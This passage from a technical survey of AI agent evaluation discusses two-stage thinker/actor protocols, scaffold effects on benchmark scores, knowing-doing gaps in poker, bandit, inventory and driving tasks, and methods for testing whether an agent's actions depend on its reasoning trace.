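Some of the notes also replaced reasoning the agent would otherwise have done. When the researchers removed the notes from the context and replayed the next turn, the model wrote an average of 317 tokens of reasoning instead of 196. In a separate timing test, the median task took 10.9% less time with Second Thought because the agent wrote less in the main thread and needed fewer turns.

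### The same query in a different interface

A scaffold can change an agent's score without adding queries. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate, persuade and give emotional support, always with one query for both reasoning and action. In the ordinary version, the agent spoke in normal replies, the other party's answers came back as user messages, and the scaffold dropped earlier reasoning. In the version the researchers call tool-mediated interaction, the agent spoke by calling a tool, the other party's answers came back as tool results, and the earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

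The split changes the interface and the memory at the same time. Chen and colleagues could separate the two effects for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, because it can also keep its reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

| Outcome | Ordinary conversation | Ordinary conversation, reasoning kept | Tool calls, reasoning kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support rating (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
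| Donation to charity (up to $2) | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The buyer's margin measures how good a price the agent got. If m is the midpoint between the buyer's and the seller's target prices, b is the buyer's target and p is the agreed price, then

margin = (m − p) / (m − b)

A buyer who wants to pay $80 and faces a seller who wants $100 scores 0 for a deal at $90, 0.6 at $84 and 1 at $80. A negotiation that ends without a deal also scores 0.

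Keeping the reasoning helped only in the price negotiations, where it accounted for about a quarter of the total improvement. The rest came with the change to tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also improved on all four measures, although its average donation rose by only two cents. MiniMax had found large gains from keeping earlier reasoning, but its agents were already using tools. Training may have taught these models to build on earlier reasoning much more in a tool loop than in a chat, which would explain both results.

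When buying, the agents also opened with lower offers and settled at lower prices. Across all tasks, they wrote 42% to 82% fewer reasoning tokens per decision. The other parties were language models too, so the size of the effect with people is unknown.

A test of a two-stage protocol must deliver observations in the same way with and without the split. Replacing a native tool loop with a thinking query and an action query, each sent as a user message, may lower the score because it removes the tool interface. The comparison would then make the split look harmful.

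### A second call that selects

In the protocols so far, the earlier call produces advice and the later one chooses the action. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tried a version in which the first call generates several possible actions and the second selects one. In the bargaining game, three players take turns proposing trades of colored chips, which each player values differently. The researchers ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with a simple prompt and with the two-call version, and compared the results with those of 216 human players.

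The second call did not substantially improve either model's results. In the game with three colors, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains from trade, and the human players captured 59%. A program written for the game, which updated its estimates of the other players' valuations after every offer, captured 74% to 80%, depending on the version of the game.

The models typically gave away many chips for a few, and other copies of the same model readily accepted, which suggests why selection did so little. Choosing among candidates can't correct this mistake if every candidate is too generous, or if the selecting call also favors generous offers. The measure may also have hidden an improvement, because it adds up the gains of all three players. A proposal that wins more for the proposer at another player's expense leaves that total unchanged.

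Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but left them out of the comparison because neither could reliably propose valid trades. A separate action query with a strict format might have allowed them to be included, whether or not it improved their play.

### Planning modules in small games

A planner that recommends each move is closer to a thinking query. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, added such a planner to four open-weight models playing games from the SmartPlay benchmark. At every step, a reflection module comments on the game so far. The planner then simulates up to three moves ahead and recommends the next move, which the agent follows. The base agent picks a move directly from the rules, the history and a list of available actions.

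The researchers ran each combination three times and reported the median and the range. A selection of their results shows how much the effect varied:

| Game | Model | Base agent, median (range) | With reflection and planner, median (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two slot machines | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 41.00 (40.55 to 41.40) | 32.05 (29.00 to 33.00) |
| Rock Paper Scissors | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.20 (21.55 to 25.05) | 30.00 (27.00 to 37.00) |
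| Rock Paper Scissors | Mistral Nemo 12B | 16.50 (16.40 to 19.05) | 11.00 (10.00 to 33.00) |
| Messenger | Mistral Nemo 12B | −0.20 (−0.20 to −0.15) | 1.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |
| Messenger | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.10) | −1.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |

In the slot machine task, the best strategy is to find the machine that pays more and keep playing it. The planner kept recommending that the agent alternate between machines, so the agent explored too long and lost money. In Rock Paper Scissors, the opponent favors some moves, and the largest model used the planner to exploit the pattern. In Messenger, where the agent carries a message past an enemy, the same model played so cautiously that it ran out of steps.

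The ranges matter more than the medians. In Messenger, Mistral's scores with the planner ranged from −1 to 1, so one more run could have changed the median substantially. A follow-up by Wong and colleagues suggests the apparent gain was mostly noise. Over five further runs of the same game, Mistral reached the goal in 7.0% of episodes without the extra modules and 7.8% with them.

The planner could also make the choice of action worse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, Mistral made illegal moves 56% of the time when the prompt listed the valid moves. With reflection and the planner, the rate was 77%, higher than for an agent that moved at random. According to Wong and colleagues, the planner often got the positions of the disks wrong partway through the puzzle. A trace that describes the situation incorrectly can lead an actor to an illegal move, so evaluators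 of small models should compare the rate of invalid actions with and without the trace.

These models are small and old by current standards, and the planner was always tested with a reflection module. The study is better evidence about noise in the scores than about the effect of planning, because three runs are too few when the method being tested makes scores more variable.

### Gains that come from the examples

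Later work has questioned the gains from ReAct, the agent loop that most of these studies use as their baseline. Yao and colleagues had credited ReAct's success to interleaving reasoning with actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested that explanation in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), using ALFWorld, the household game from the mug example. ReAct's prompt for this game contains two worked examples that include thoughts, both for the type of task the agent is about to attempt. The researchers edited the examples and measured the success rate.

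| Model | Original examples | Thoughts moved to the start | Thoughts replaced with empty phrases | Examples of a different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The empty phrases, which were stock prompts with no information about the task, worked about as well as real thoughts or better for the three GPT models. Moving all the thoughts to the start of the example also helped these models considerably. Success collapsed for every model when both examples showed a different type of task, even though the rooms, objects and commands were of the same kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered to 32.0% when it was given one example of each type of task, including the right one. It also fell to 1.6% when the examples showed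 the right type of task but used synonyms for the names of objects and places, a change that lowered the other models' scores by at most 10 points. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely imitating a similar example.

Their data support that conclusion better for the GPT models than for Claude 3 Opus, which lost nearly half its successes when they made the thoughts in the examples meaningless. They edited only those thoughts. The agents still wrote their own as they played, so the experiment does not measure the effect of changing an agent's actual reasoning. Current agents also often work without examples, as in TALES.

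The result still matters for comparisons between protocols, because a builder who splits a turn has to write two prompts instead of one. If the new action prompt contains an example that resembles the test tasks, or the old combined prompt had one that no longer fits, the score can change by more than any effect these studies attribute to planning. It is safest to use no examples, or to give both versions the same ones.

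### Comparing models across protocols

In METR's preliminary results, Claude Opus 4.5 appears to do better with the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 with Triframe. A leaderboard that ran every model in ReAct would therefore favor Opus, and using Triframe instead would favor GPT-5. Either leaderboard would accurately measure how well each model works in the chosen scaffold.

METR's main measurements use the better-suited scaffold for each model. This comes closer to measuring what a model can do, but it tends to inflate scores if the evaluator picks the scaffold using the test tasks. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, as with 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%. The highest of the three scores will on average be about 4 points above the true value. This gives a model tested in three scaffolds an advantage over a model tested in one. Choosing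 the scaffold on a separate set of tasks avoids this.

Starace found no trend of the problem fading as models improved, despite having predicted one. On the harder questions, with crashed attempts excluded, the gap between scaffolds was larger for the most capable Claude model than for the mid-sized one. Improvement can also make a model less suited to a fixed protocol, as with the RACE-trained agents that learnt to skip needless traces.

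Some published tables mix one-stage and two-stage protocols. In TALES, Cui and colleagues used a second query to get actions from DeepSeek-R1, but not from most of the other models. Aider's leaderboard has listed an architect and editor pair, labeled as such, next to single models. When one model reasons and another chooses the action, the score may be a poor measure of one of them, because a weak actor can match most of a strong thinker's accuracy by copying its conclusion.

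A two-stage agent's score therefore depends on the thinker, the actor and the scaffold together. To compare two models, an evaluator has to hold the rest of the combination fixed or report results for several combinations. If a leaderboard entry names only the model and omits the handoff, the rule for invalid actions and the number of tokens read and written, readers can't tell whether a ten-point lead comes from the model or the scaffold.

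## Telling bad reasoning from bad execution

When a two-stage agent makes a bad move, either the thinker reached the wrong conclusion or the actor failed to carry out the right one. The score is not enough to tell which error occurred, but the log often is, because it contains both the conclusion and the action.

### Four outcomes of a turn

Suppose an evaluator knows the right move at every turn. Let C be the event that the trace's conclusion is right, and A the event that the action is right. Then

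P(A) = P(C) · P(A | C) + P(not C) · P(A | not C)

For example, suppose a thinker reaches the right conclusion on 80 of 100 turns. The actor makes the right move after 72 of those and after 5 of the other 20.

| | Right action | Wrong action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right conclusion | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong conclusion | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The formula gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.77, or 77 right moves in 100. A program that executed every conclusion exactly would make 80. The net loss of three comes from 8 right conclusions that the actor failed to carry out and 5 wrong conclusions after which it still made the right move. Some of those 5 may be corrections rather than accidents, since an actor that can see the game may notice the thinker's mistake. In that case, forcing the actor to obey would remove a useful check.

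Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, sorted the steps of agents that operate phone apps into the same four cells. They call a right conclusion followed by a wrong action an execution gap, and a wrong conclusion followed by a right action a reasoning gap. Execution gaps were more common, and the largest models still had a sizable number of them. Many of these errors may arise when the agent has to turn a decision, such as tapping a button, into a position on the screen.

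*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) measured what would happen if the car carried out exactly the actions stated in a driving model's reasoning. A program turned each stated action into a path and compared its score with that of the path the model had produced. The stated actions scored better, except in the Alpamayo family of models.

### The knowing-doing gap

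Researchers often call execution failures a knowing-doing gap, meaning that the agent states the right decision or belief and then acts against it. But they use the term for several different failures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that can write a correct algorithm for a problem but can't follow it.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a bandit task. The agent sees a row of colored buttons, each with a different unknown average reward, and gets 50 presses. Pressing the best button so far earns reward now, while pressing others may reveal a better one. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) balances the two by giving each button a value:

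value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of steps and n is how many times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons the agent has rarely tried and infinite for those it has never tried, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model, to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the values and act on them in 64 games. They counted the model as knowing what to do if the button with the highest UCB value in its calculations also had the highest true UCB value. They classed its action as optimal if it pressed that button, greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and other if it did neither.

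The model's calculations were right 87% of the time, but it then took the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures of 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy actions. One caption implies that the 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions, in which case the optimal action followed about 24% of the correct calculations.

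The paper's example response suggests an error in reasoning rather than execution. The model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave every other button an infinite value, but then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. The action matched the conclusion, so an actor that followed the conclusion perfectly would have made the same mistake. The error came between the calculation and the conclusion, a step that Schmied and colleagues did not score separately. Their test of knowledge is also easy to pass when some buttons remain untried, because the model only has to recognize that those buttons have infinite values.

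In another test, the scaffold made the model try every button once before choosing freely. Gemma2 27B then came close to UCB's performance, so its main weakness was exploration.

The researchers also trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. Afterwards, both earned rewards closer to what they would have got by always pressing the best button. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing a new button during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the 2B model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model. Their evidence is that the smaller models played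 better.

*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar task with three options and found a much larger problem in the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of steps and chose the right option on 41.6% of those steps. After training as a paper-reading agent, it reached 16.5% and 50.3%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the 13.7% may be this low because many replies had no usable calculation. Better execution would help a model this weak very little, because even acting on every correct calculation would account for right actions on only 13.7% of steps.

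### From conclusion to action

To test execution alone, an evaluator has to compare the agent's action with its announced decision. The evaluator must read that decision correctly but doesn't need to know the right move.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the reading matters. The agents played Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and bets as shared cards appear. Each of three models filled all four seats at a table for 200 hands, with a different prompt for each seat. One prompt told the agent to think step by step, write its chosen move on a line beginning "DECISION:", and then repeat the move as JSON for the game to execute.

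Wang extracted the conclusions with two parsers. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the decision line.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Replies parsed | Mismatch, decision line | Replies parsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
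| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text parser went wrong because agents discuss moves they don't make. In an invented example, if an agent wrote "I should raise. Against a tighter player it would be best to call", the parser would record a call. An evaluator who relied on the parser would conclude that Haiku acts against its own decisions a quarter of the time.

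Flash-Lite gives the cleanest comparison between the parsers. Haiku's decision-line figure seems to come mostly or entirely from a separate run with a more detailed prompt, since its confidence interval is too narrow for the few hundred decisions in the main run. Some of the difference between Haiku's two figures could therefore come from the prompt rather than the parser.

DeepSeek's 1.4% excludes the 38% of replies that lacked the decision line. The model returns its reasoning in a separate field and sometimes ended its turn before writing the labeled answer, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The scaffold then used a fallback move. Excluding these replies makes sense for measuring whether an agent follows its announced decisions, but the missing answers could affect the agent's results far more than the mismatches do. If the reasoning had found the right move on one of those turns and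 the fallback was wrong, that would also be an execution loss.

Misread conclusions also distort the four-cell table. Suppose the actor follows all 80 right conclusions and all 20 wrong ones, but the parser misreads one conclusion in ten. The parser would record about 8 of the right conclusions as wrong, and these would look like accidental gains. It would also misread about 2 of the wrong conclusions, and any it recorded as right would look like execution losses.

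Using a model to identify the action that a reasoning trace reaches can introduce a different bias. Dong and colleagues gave their model the history and the current screenshot along with the trace, because a trace may say only "click the confirm button below". But a model that sees the screen may infer the right action from a vague trace that never settled on one, and the agent's error would then count as bad execution rather than bad reasoning. Their model was also one of the agents under test. They checked it against human labels on a sample of 1,800 steps and found high accuracy, but they dropped the cases on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, which were probably the hardest to interpret.

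Looking for the right answer anywhere in the reasoning is even riskier. In a test of cancer-treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a "knowledge-to-action gap" in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, where the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision didn't reflect it. This measure would count a model as knowing the answer even if it had considered the right step and rejected it, which is a mistake in reasoning.

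An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did find a mismatch between reasoning and action. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that folding was best and then raised. GPT-4.1 mini rated 20 traces per model for consistency between reasoning and action on a scale from 0 to 2, and the models' average scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. But every model scored higher on consistency than on factual accuracy or the quality of its game theory, so this study also found bigger problems in the reasoning than in the execution.

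Mismatches are rare in software agents too. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labeled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents. The action did not match the preceding thought in 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover.

Mismatches between reasoning and action were more common in failed runs. OpenHands had them in 3.5% of steps in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 4.8% and 0%. In one RepairAgent run, the agent found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The resulting confusion extended the run to 38 steps, although a correct patch had been available by the sixth.

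These comparisons don't show that mismatches generally cause failure. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of its 10 successful runs. But the failed runs were also longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22, so they had more chances to contain a mismatch. Harder bugs could also cause both the mismatches and the failures.

### From reasoning to conclusion

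An agent can follow its conclusion exactly and still fail because the conclusion doesn't follow from its own reasoning. Wang tested this with a prompt that made the agent write four labeled lines before its move: its equity, the pot odds, the rule for choosing, and its decision. Equity is the agent's estimated chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the cost of calling divided by what the pot would hold after the call:

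pot odds = call / (pot + call)

Calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10/60, or about 0.167. The prompt included the rule for choosing a move: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. A simulation estimated the true equity, and applying the same rule to that estimate gave a reference move.

Haiku made 2,032 decisions, of which 1,928 had all the labels. It chose the reference move 62.1% of the time. Wang could classify 653 of its 731 errors:

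- In 37.8%, the stated equity was more than 0.15 from the simulated value.
- In 33.4%, the agent stated a plausible equity and the correct rule, then announced a decision that contradicted the rule.
- The other 28.8% were close calls near a threshold.

In one case of rule misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but decided to call because the hand was only marginally strong. It then called, so a check that compared only the announced decision with the action would have missed the error.

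In 99.5% of the 218 misapplications, the agent erred toward caution by folding, checking or calling when its rule required a raise. Wang argues that poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. But the rule itself explains some of the asymmetry. Raising is the boldest move available, so whenever the rule requires a raise, any other choice is cautious by definition. The rule also requires raises very often. For example, a player who can stay in for free has pot odds of 0 and must raise with any equity above 5%. A better test of caution would compare the agent's error rate when the rule required a raise with its error rate when the rule required a fold or a call.

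Two other results support Wang's explanation that Haiku was hedging. The stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, too much for most of these cases to be slips in comparing nearly equal numbers. And when a new prompt told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing the strength of its hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

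It is debatable whether the agent was wrong to hedge. Equity above the pot odds justifies calling, but a good player wouldn't always raise with it. The decision was still invalid under the stated rule, and a reader of the log who trusted that rule would have predicted the wrong move.

DeepSeek's errors had different causes. It misapplied the rule in 3.1% of fully parsed decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the same test. About half of its classifiable errors came from poor equity estimates, which were mostly too low. A mechanical instruction would help it less, because applying the rule correctly to a wrong estimate can still produce the wrong move.

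Giving the models the rule without asking for written reasoning did not reliably help any of them. Flash-Lite chose the reference move least often with this prompt (49.3%), and Haiku did worse than when it reasoned step by step (54.6% against 61.0%). DeepSeek had its best result with the rule (59.9%), but the differences between its four prompts were small enough to be chance.

### From a correct diagnosis to a good decision

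In poker, an agent chooses among a few moves, and Wang's rule identifies one as right. In longer tasks, an agent may understand its situation and still not know what to do. To measure how much this hurts its performance, an evaluator needs to know how well an agent with the same information could have done.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a benchmark built to provide this comparison. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier health, change over time, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them in a weekly report. Each week it has to place an order and write a rationale for it.

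The reference policy, which Deb and Krishnan call a fair oracle, reads the same reports. It calculates the probability of each hidden state with Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Earlier benchmarks had used oracles that could see the hidden state, so an agent's shortfall mixed what it could not have known with what it failed to act on. At the other end of the scale is a simple policy that ignores every warning sign and tops up the stock to a fixed level. An agent's skill score is

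skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of agent) / (cost of simple policy − cost of oracle)

Each agent ran once on each of 50 scenarios, and another model read the rationales and recorded which problems they named. In one run, the simple policy cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore closed 26% of the gap between the simple policy and the oracle, which gives it a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means that the agent would have done better to ignore the warning signs.

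| Model | Problems detected | Skill | Out of stock, problem named | Out of stock, problem missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally well, usually within a week, but their costs differed greatly. In scenarios with long-lasting port congestion, they ran short of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem.

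This stockout rate is a poor measure of execution. Every model ran short more often in weeks when it had named the problem than when it had missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to manage. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, and the rate doesn't capture overreactions. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It locked in its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air shipping and ordered another 80 units when 117 were already on the way, although customers bought only about 20 a week.

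Sonnet made the opposite mistake. It had run out of stock while 104 units were stuck behind a port it had identified as congested. In its rationale, it counted those units as adequate supply and decided against another order, and it then ordered nothing. As in the bandit task, the action matched the conclusion. Deb and Krishnan call this a knowing-doing gap because Sonnet's diagnosis was right, but Sonnet went wrong in deciding what the diagnosis required.

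The detection figures may overstate how well the agents identified problems. They don't penalize false alarms, so an agent that reported every possible problem every week would be credited with detecting them all. The oracle is given the true probabilities of the hidden changes, while the agents receive only a general description, so it can better forecast how long congestion will last. Some of the agents' shortfall may come from poorer forecasts.

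Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar loss inside a model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers trained classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activations where it believed it was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value lost by its chosen move a, compared with the best move given those estimated beliefs:

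gap = maxₐ′ E[V(state after a′)] − E[V(state after a)]

E is the average over the states the agent might be in, and V is the inferred value of the next state. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned, so its moves fitted the estimated beliefs better after reasoning. However, the probes recovered its location less accurately after reasoning (13.1%, against 34.8% without it).

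These numbers depend on weak estimates of the model's values. The estimates predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The estimates before reasoning were hardly better than chance, so we can conclude little from the first gap. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps hard to compare.

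Direct questions give clearer evidence. In a subset of runs, Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points, asked the model about its surroundings and made it choose a move. In 66 of 161 cases where it switched from an optimal move to a worse one, it still answered all six questions about the current state correctly, so the reasoning had gone wrong without an error in those basic facts. By the end of the trace, the move it chose when forced to answer matched the one it actually made in every case.

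The paper also describes three moves into walls where the model, in a separate query, correctly reported that the way was blocked. These moves come closest to acting against a known fact, but because the queries were separate, the model may not have considered the wall when it chose the move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found that models made poor use of accurate beliefs in games, even when they had stated those beliefs.

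Measuring reasoning and action in separate queries can exaggerate the gap between them or reverse it. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models in one query which tools a task required, and in another let them work freely on the same task. When a task needed no tools, GPT-5.5 recognized this 68.1% of the time but avoided using any only 32.7% of the time. GPT-4o recognized it only 24.4% of the time but avoided using tools 46.5% of the time. Neither query included the answer to the other, so the models were not overriding a decision in their context, and the difference could come from the two prompts.

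### How far the findings conflict

Rates of 0.7% and 58% look contradictory when both describe a gap between knowing and doing. The studies compare different things, however.

| Study | What counts as knowing | What counts as doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, decision line | The announced move | The move sent to the game |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | The thought before an action | The action |
| Schmied and colleagues | The best button in the calculations | The button pressed |
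| Deb and Krishnan | A correctly named problem | Enough stock that week |
| Okcu and colleagues | Estimated beliefs and values | The move made |
| Li and colleagues | Tools listed in a separate query | Tools used |

Wang's decision lines isolate the last step, from a stated decision to the action. The software study nearly does the same, and both found mismatches in fewer than 4% of cases. The other studies include the step in which the agent decides what to do with what it knows. Agents can fail much more often at that step and still carry out their decisions almost perfectly, as the green button and Sonnet's missing order show. Work on coding agents fits this pattern. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites two earlier studies that traced most failures to flawed reasoning or to errors such as acting on false premises.

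The phone-agent results are harder to reconcile with the poker results. Dong and colleagues' way of reading conclusions may have inflated the execution gaps, but the tasks also differ in how hard it is to turn a decision into an action. In poker, an agent that has decided to raise mostly has to repeat the word. A phone agent has to find the right spot on the screen, and a coding agent may have to turn one sentence of its plan into a hundred lines of code. Execution errors should be more common in such tasks, so Wang's low rates probably apply best to agents that choose from a short list of moves.

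### Measuring a separate actor

All of Wang's agents wrote the decision and the action in a single reply. The model produced the JSON action shortly after the decision line, with its whole answer still in context. A separate actor may be a different model, or may receive a new instruction or only part of the trace, so its mismatch rate needs to be tested separately.

The thinker can end each trace with a tagged line that names one legal command, and a program can compare that line with the actor's command. If no mismatch occurs in 300 independent turns, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Turns from the same game tend to resemble each other, so a real test would need more than 300. The evaluator should also run the agent without the tag, because having to name a command may change how the thinker reasons.

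To compare two actors, an evaluator should give both the same saved traces, because P(A | C) depends on the difficulty of the turns as well as on the actor, and an actor paired with a better thinker may face a different set of right conclusions. The log should also include the exact text each actor received. If the handoff cut off the tagged line, the actor never saw the decision it seems to have failed to follow. For agents with a planner and an executor, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates failures in the plan, the handoff, the execution and the final check.

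Even a low mismatch rate would not prove that the actor used the trace, because an actor that also sees the game state might have chosen the same move without it.

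## Testing whether the action depends on the trace

In the mug game, the actor put the plate down, which matched the trace's conclusion. But the actor had also read the game's history, so it might have made the same move without the trace. To find out, an evaluator has to change only the trace and see whether the action changes.

### Agreement without dependence

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, pointed out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The low mismatch rates in poker and bug fixing therefore can't show that the action depends on the trace.

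Driving models show that agreement and dependence can come apart in both directions. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested models that take in camera images, write some reasoning and then output a path for the car. Where the reasoning committed to going left or right, the researchers checked whether the path ended on that side. They also edited the reasoning, kept the images and the car's recent motion fixed, and measured how far the path moved:

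effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. Subtracting the paraphrase term removes the movement that any rewording would cause. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model (test set) | Path on the stated side | Trace deleted | Trace replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
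| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 92.6% | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 89.2% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 48.8% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 45.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

AutoVLA nearly always drove in the direction its reasoning stated, but deleting the reasoning changed its path more than changing the stated decision did. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated direction about as often as a coin toss would, yet it responded the most to changes in the reasoning's meaning. A fourth model, ORION, like AutoVLA, responded mainly to whether any normal text was present.

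The figures for the stated side may understate agreement, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of its starting direction. The distances also don't show whether a path moved the way the edited text specified. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect 19.5% as large could still matter on the road.

### Ways to change a trace

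In the notation used for the protocol, a test of trace dependence compares p₂(a | x′, h(r)) with p₂(a | x′, h(r*)), where r* is the changed trace and x′ is the same in both. If the evaluator can read the actor's probabilities, one measure of the difference is

½ Σₐ | p₂(a | x′, h(r)) − p₂(a | x′, h(r*)) |

This is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if the two traces never lead to the same action. With a closed model, the evaluator can only count how often the action changes, and some of those changes will happen by chance. An actor that picks one command 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will give different commands in 32% of pairs of runs, even with identical traces. The test therefore needs a control in which the actor is run twice on the original trace.

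The usual changes would look like this in the mug game:

| Change | What the actor receives | What a different action would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | No trace | The actor needed some text there |
| Truncate | The first two sentences | The missing part mattered |
| Filler | Dots of the same length | The content mattered, not just the extra tokens |
| Paraphrase | The same reasoning in other words | The wording mattered |
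| Edit | "I should take the mug" as the last sentence | That statement mattered |
| Swap | A trace from a game in which the agent's hands are empty | The trace can override the history |

Deleting a trace or filling it with dots can also disrupt a model's output simply because such input was rare in its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." because earlier work found that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements.

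The evaluator must also decide whether the model rewrites the rest of the trace after an edit. If the program changes an early sentence and the model rewrites what follows, the model may notice the error and correct it. The answer then stays the same, but it may still depend on the corrected reasoning. To test an actor, the evaluator should keep the entire edited trace unchanged and have the actor generate only the action.

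### Lanham and colleagues' tests

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned step by step, and a new message then asked for the single most likely answer. This is close to a two-stage protocol in which both queries go to the same model and the second includes the whole first exchange.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and recorded how often the answer still matched the one given after the full reasoning. They plotted that share against the fraction of the reasoning kept and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. In a separate test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

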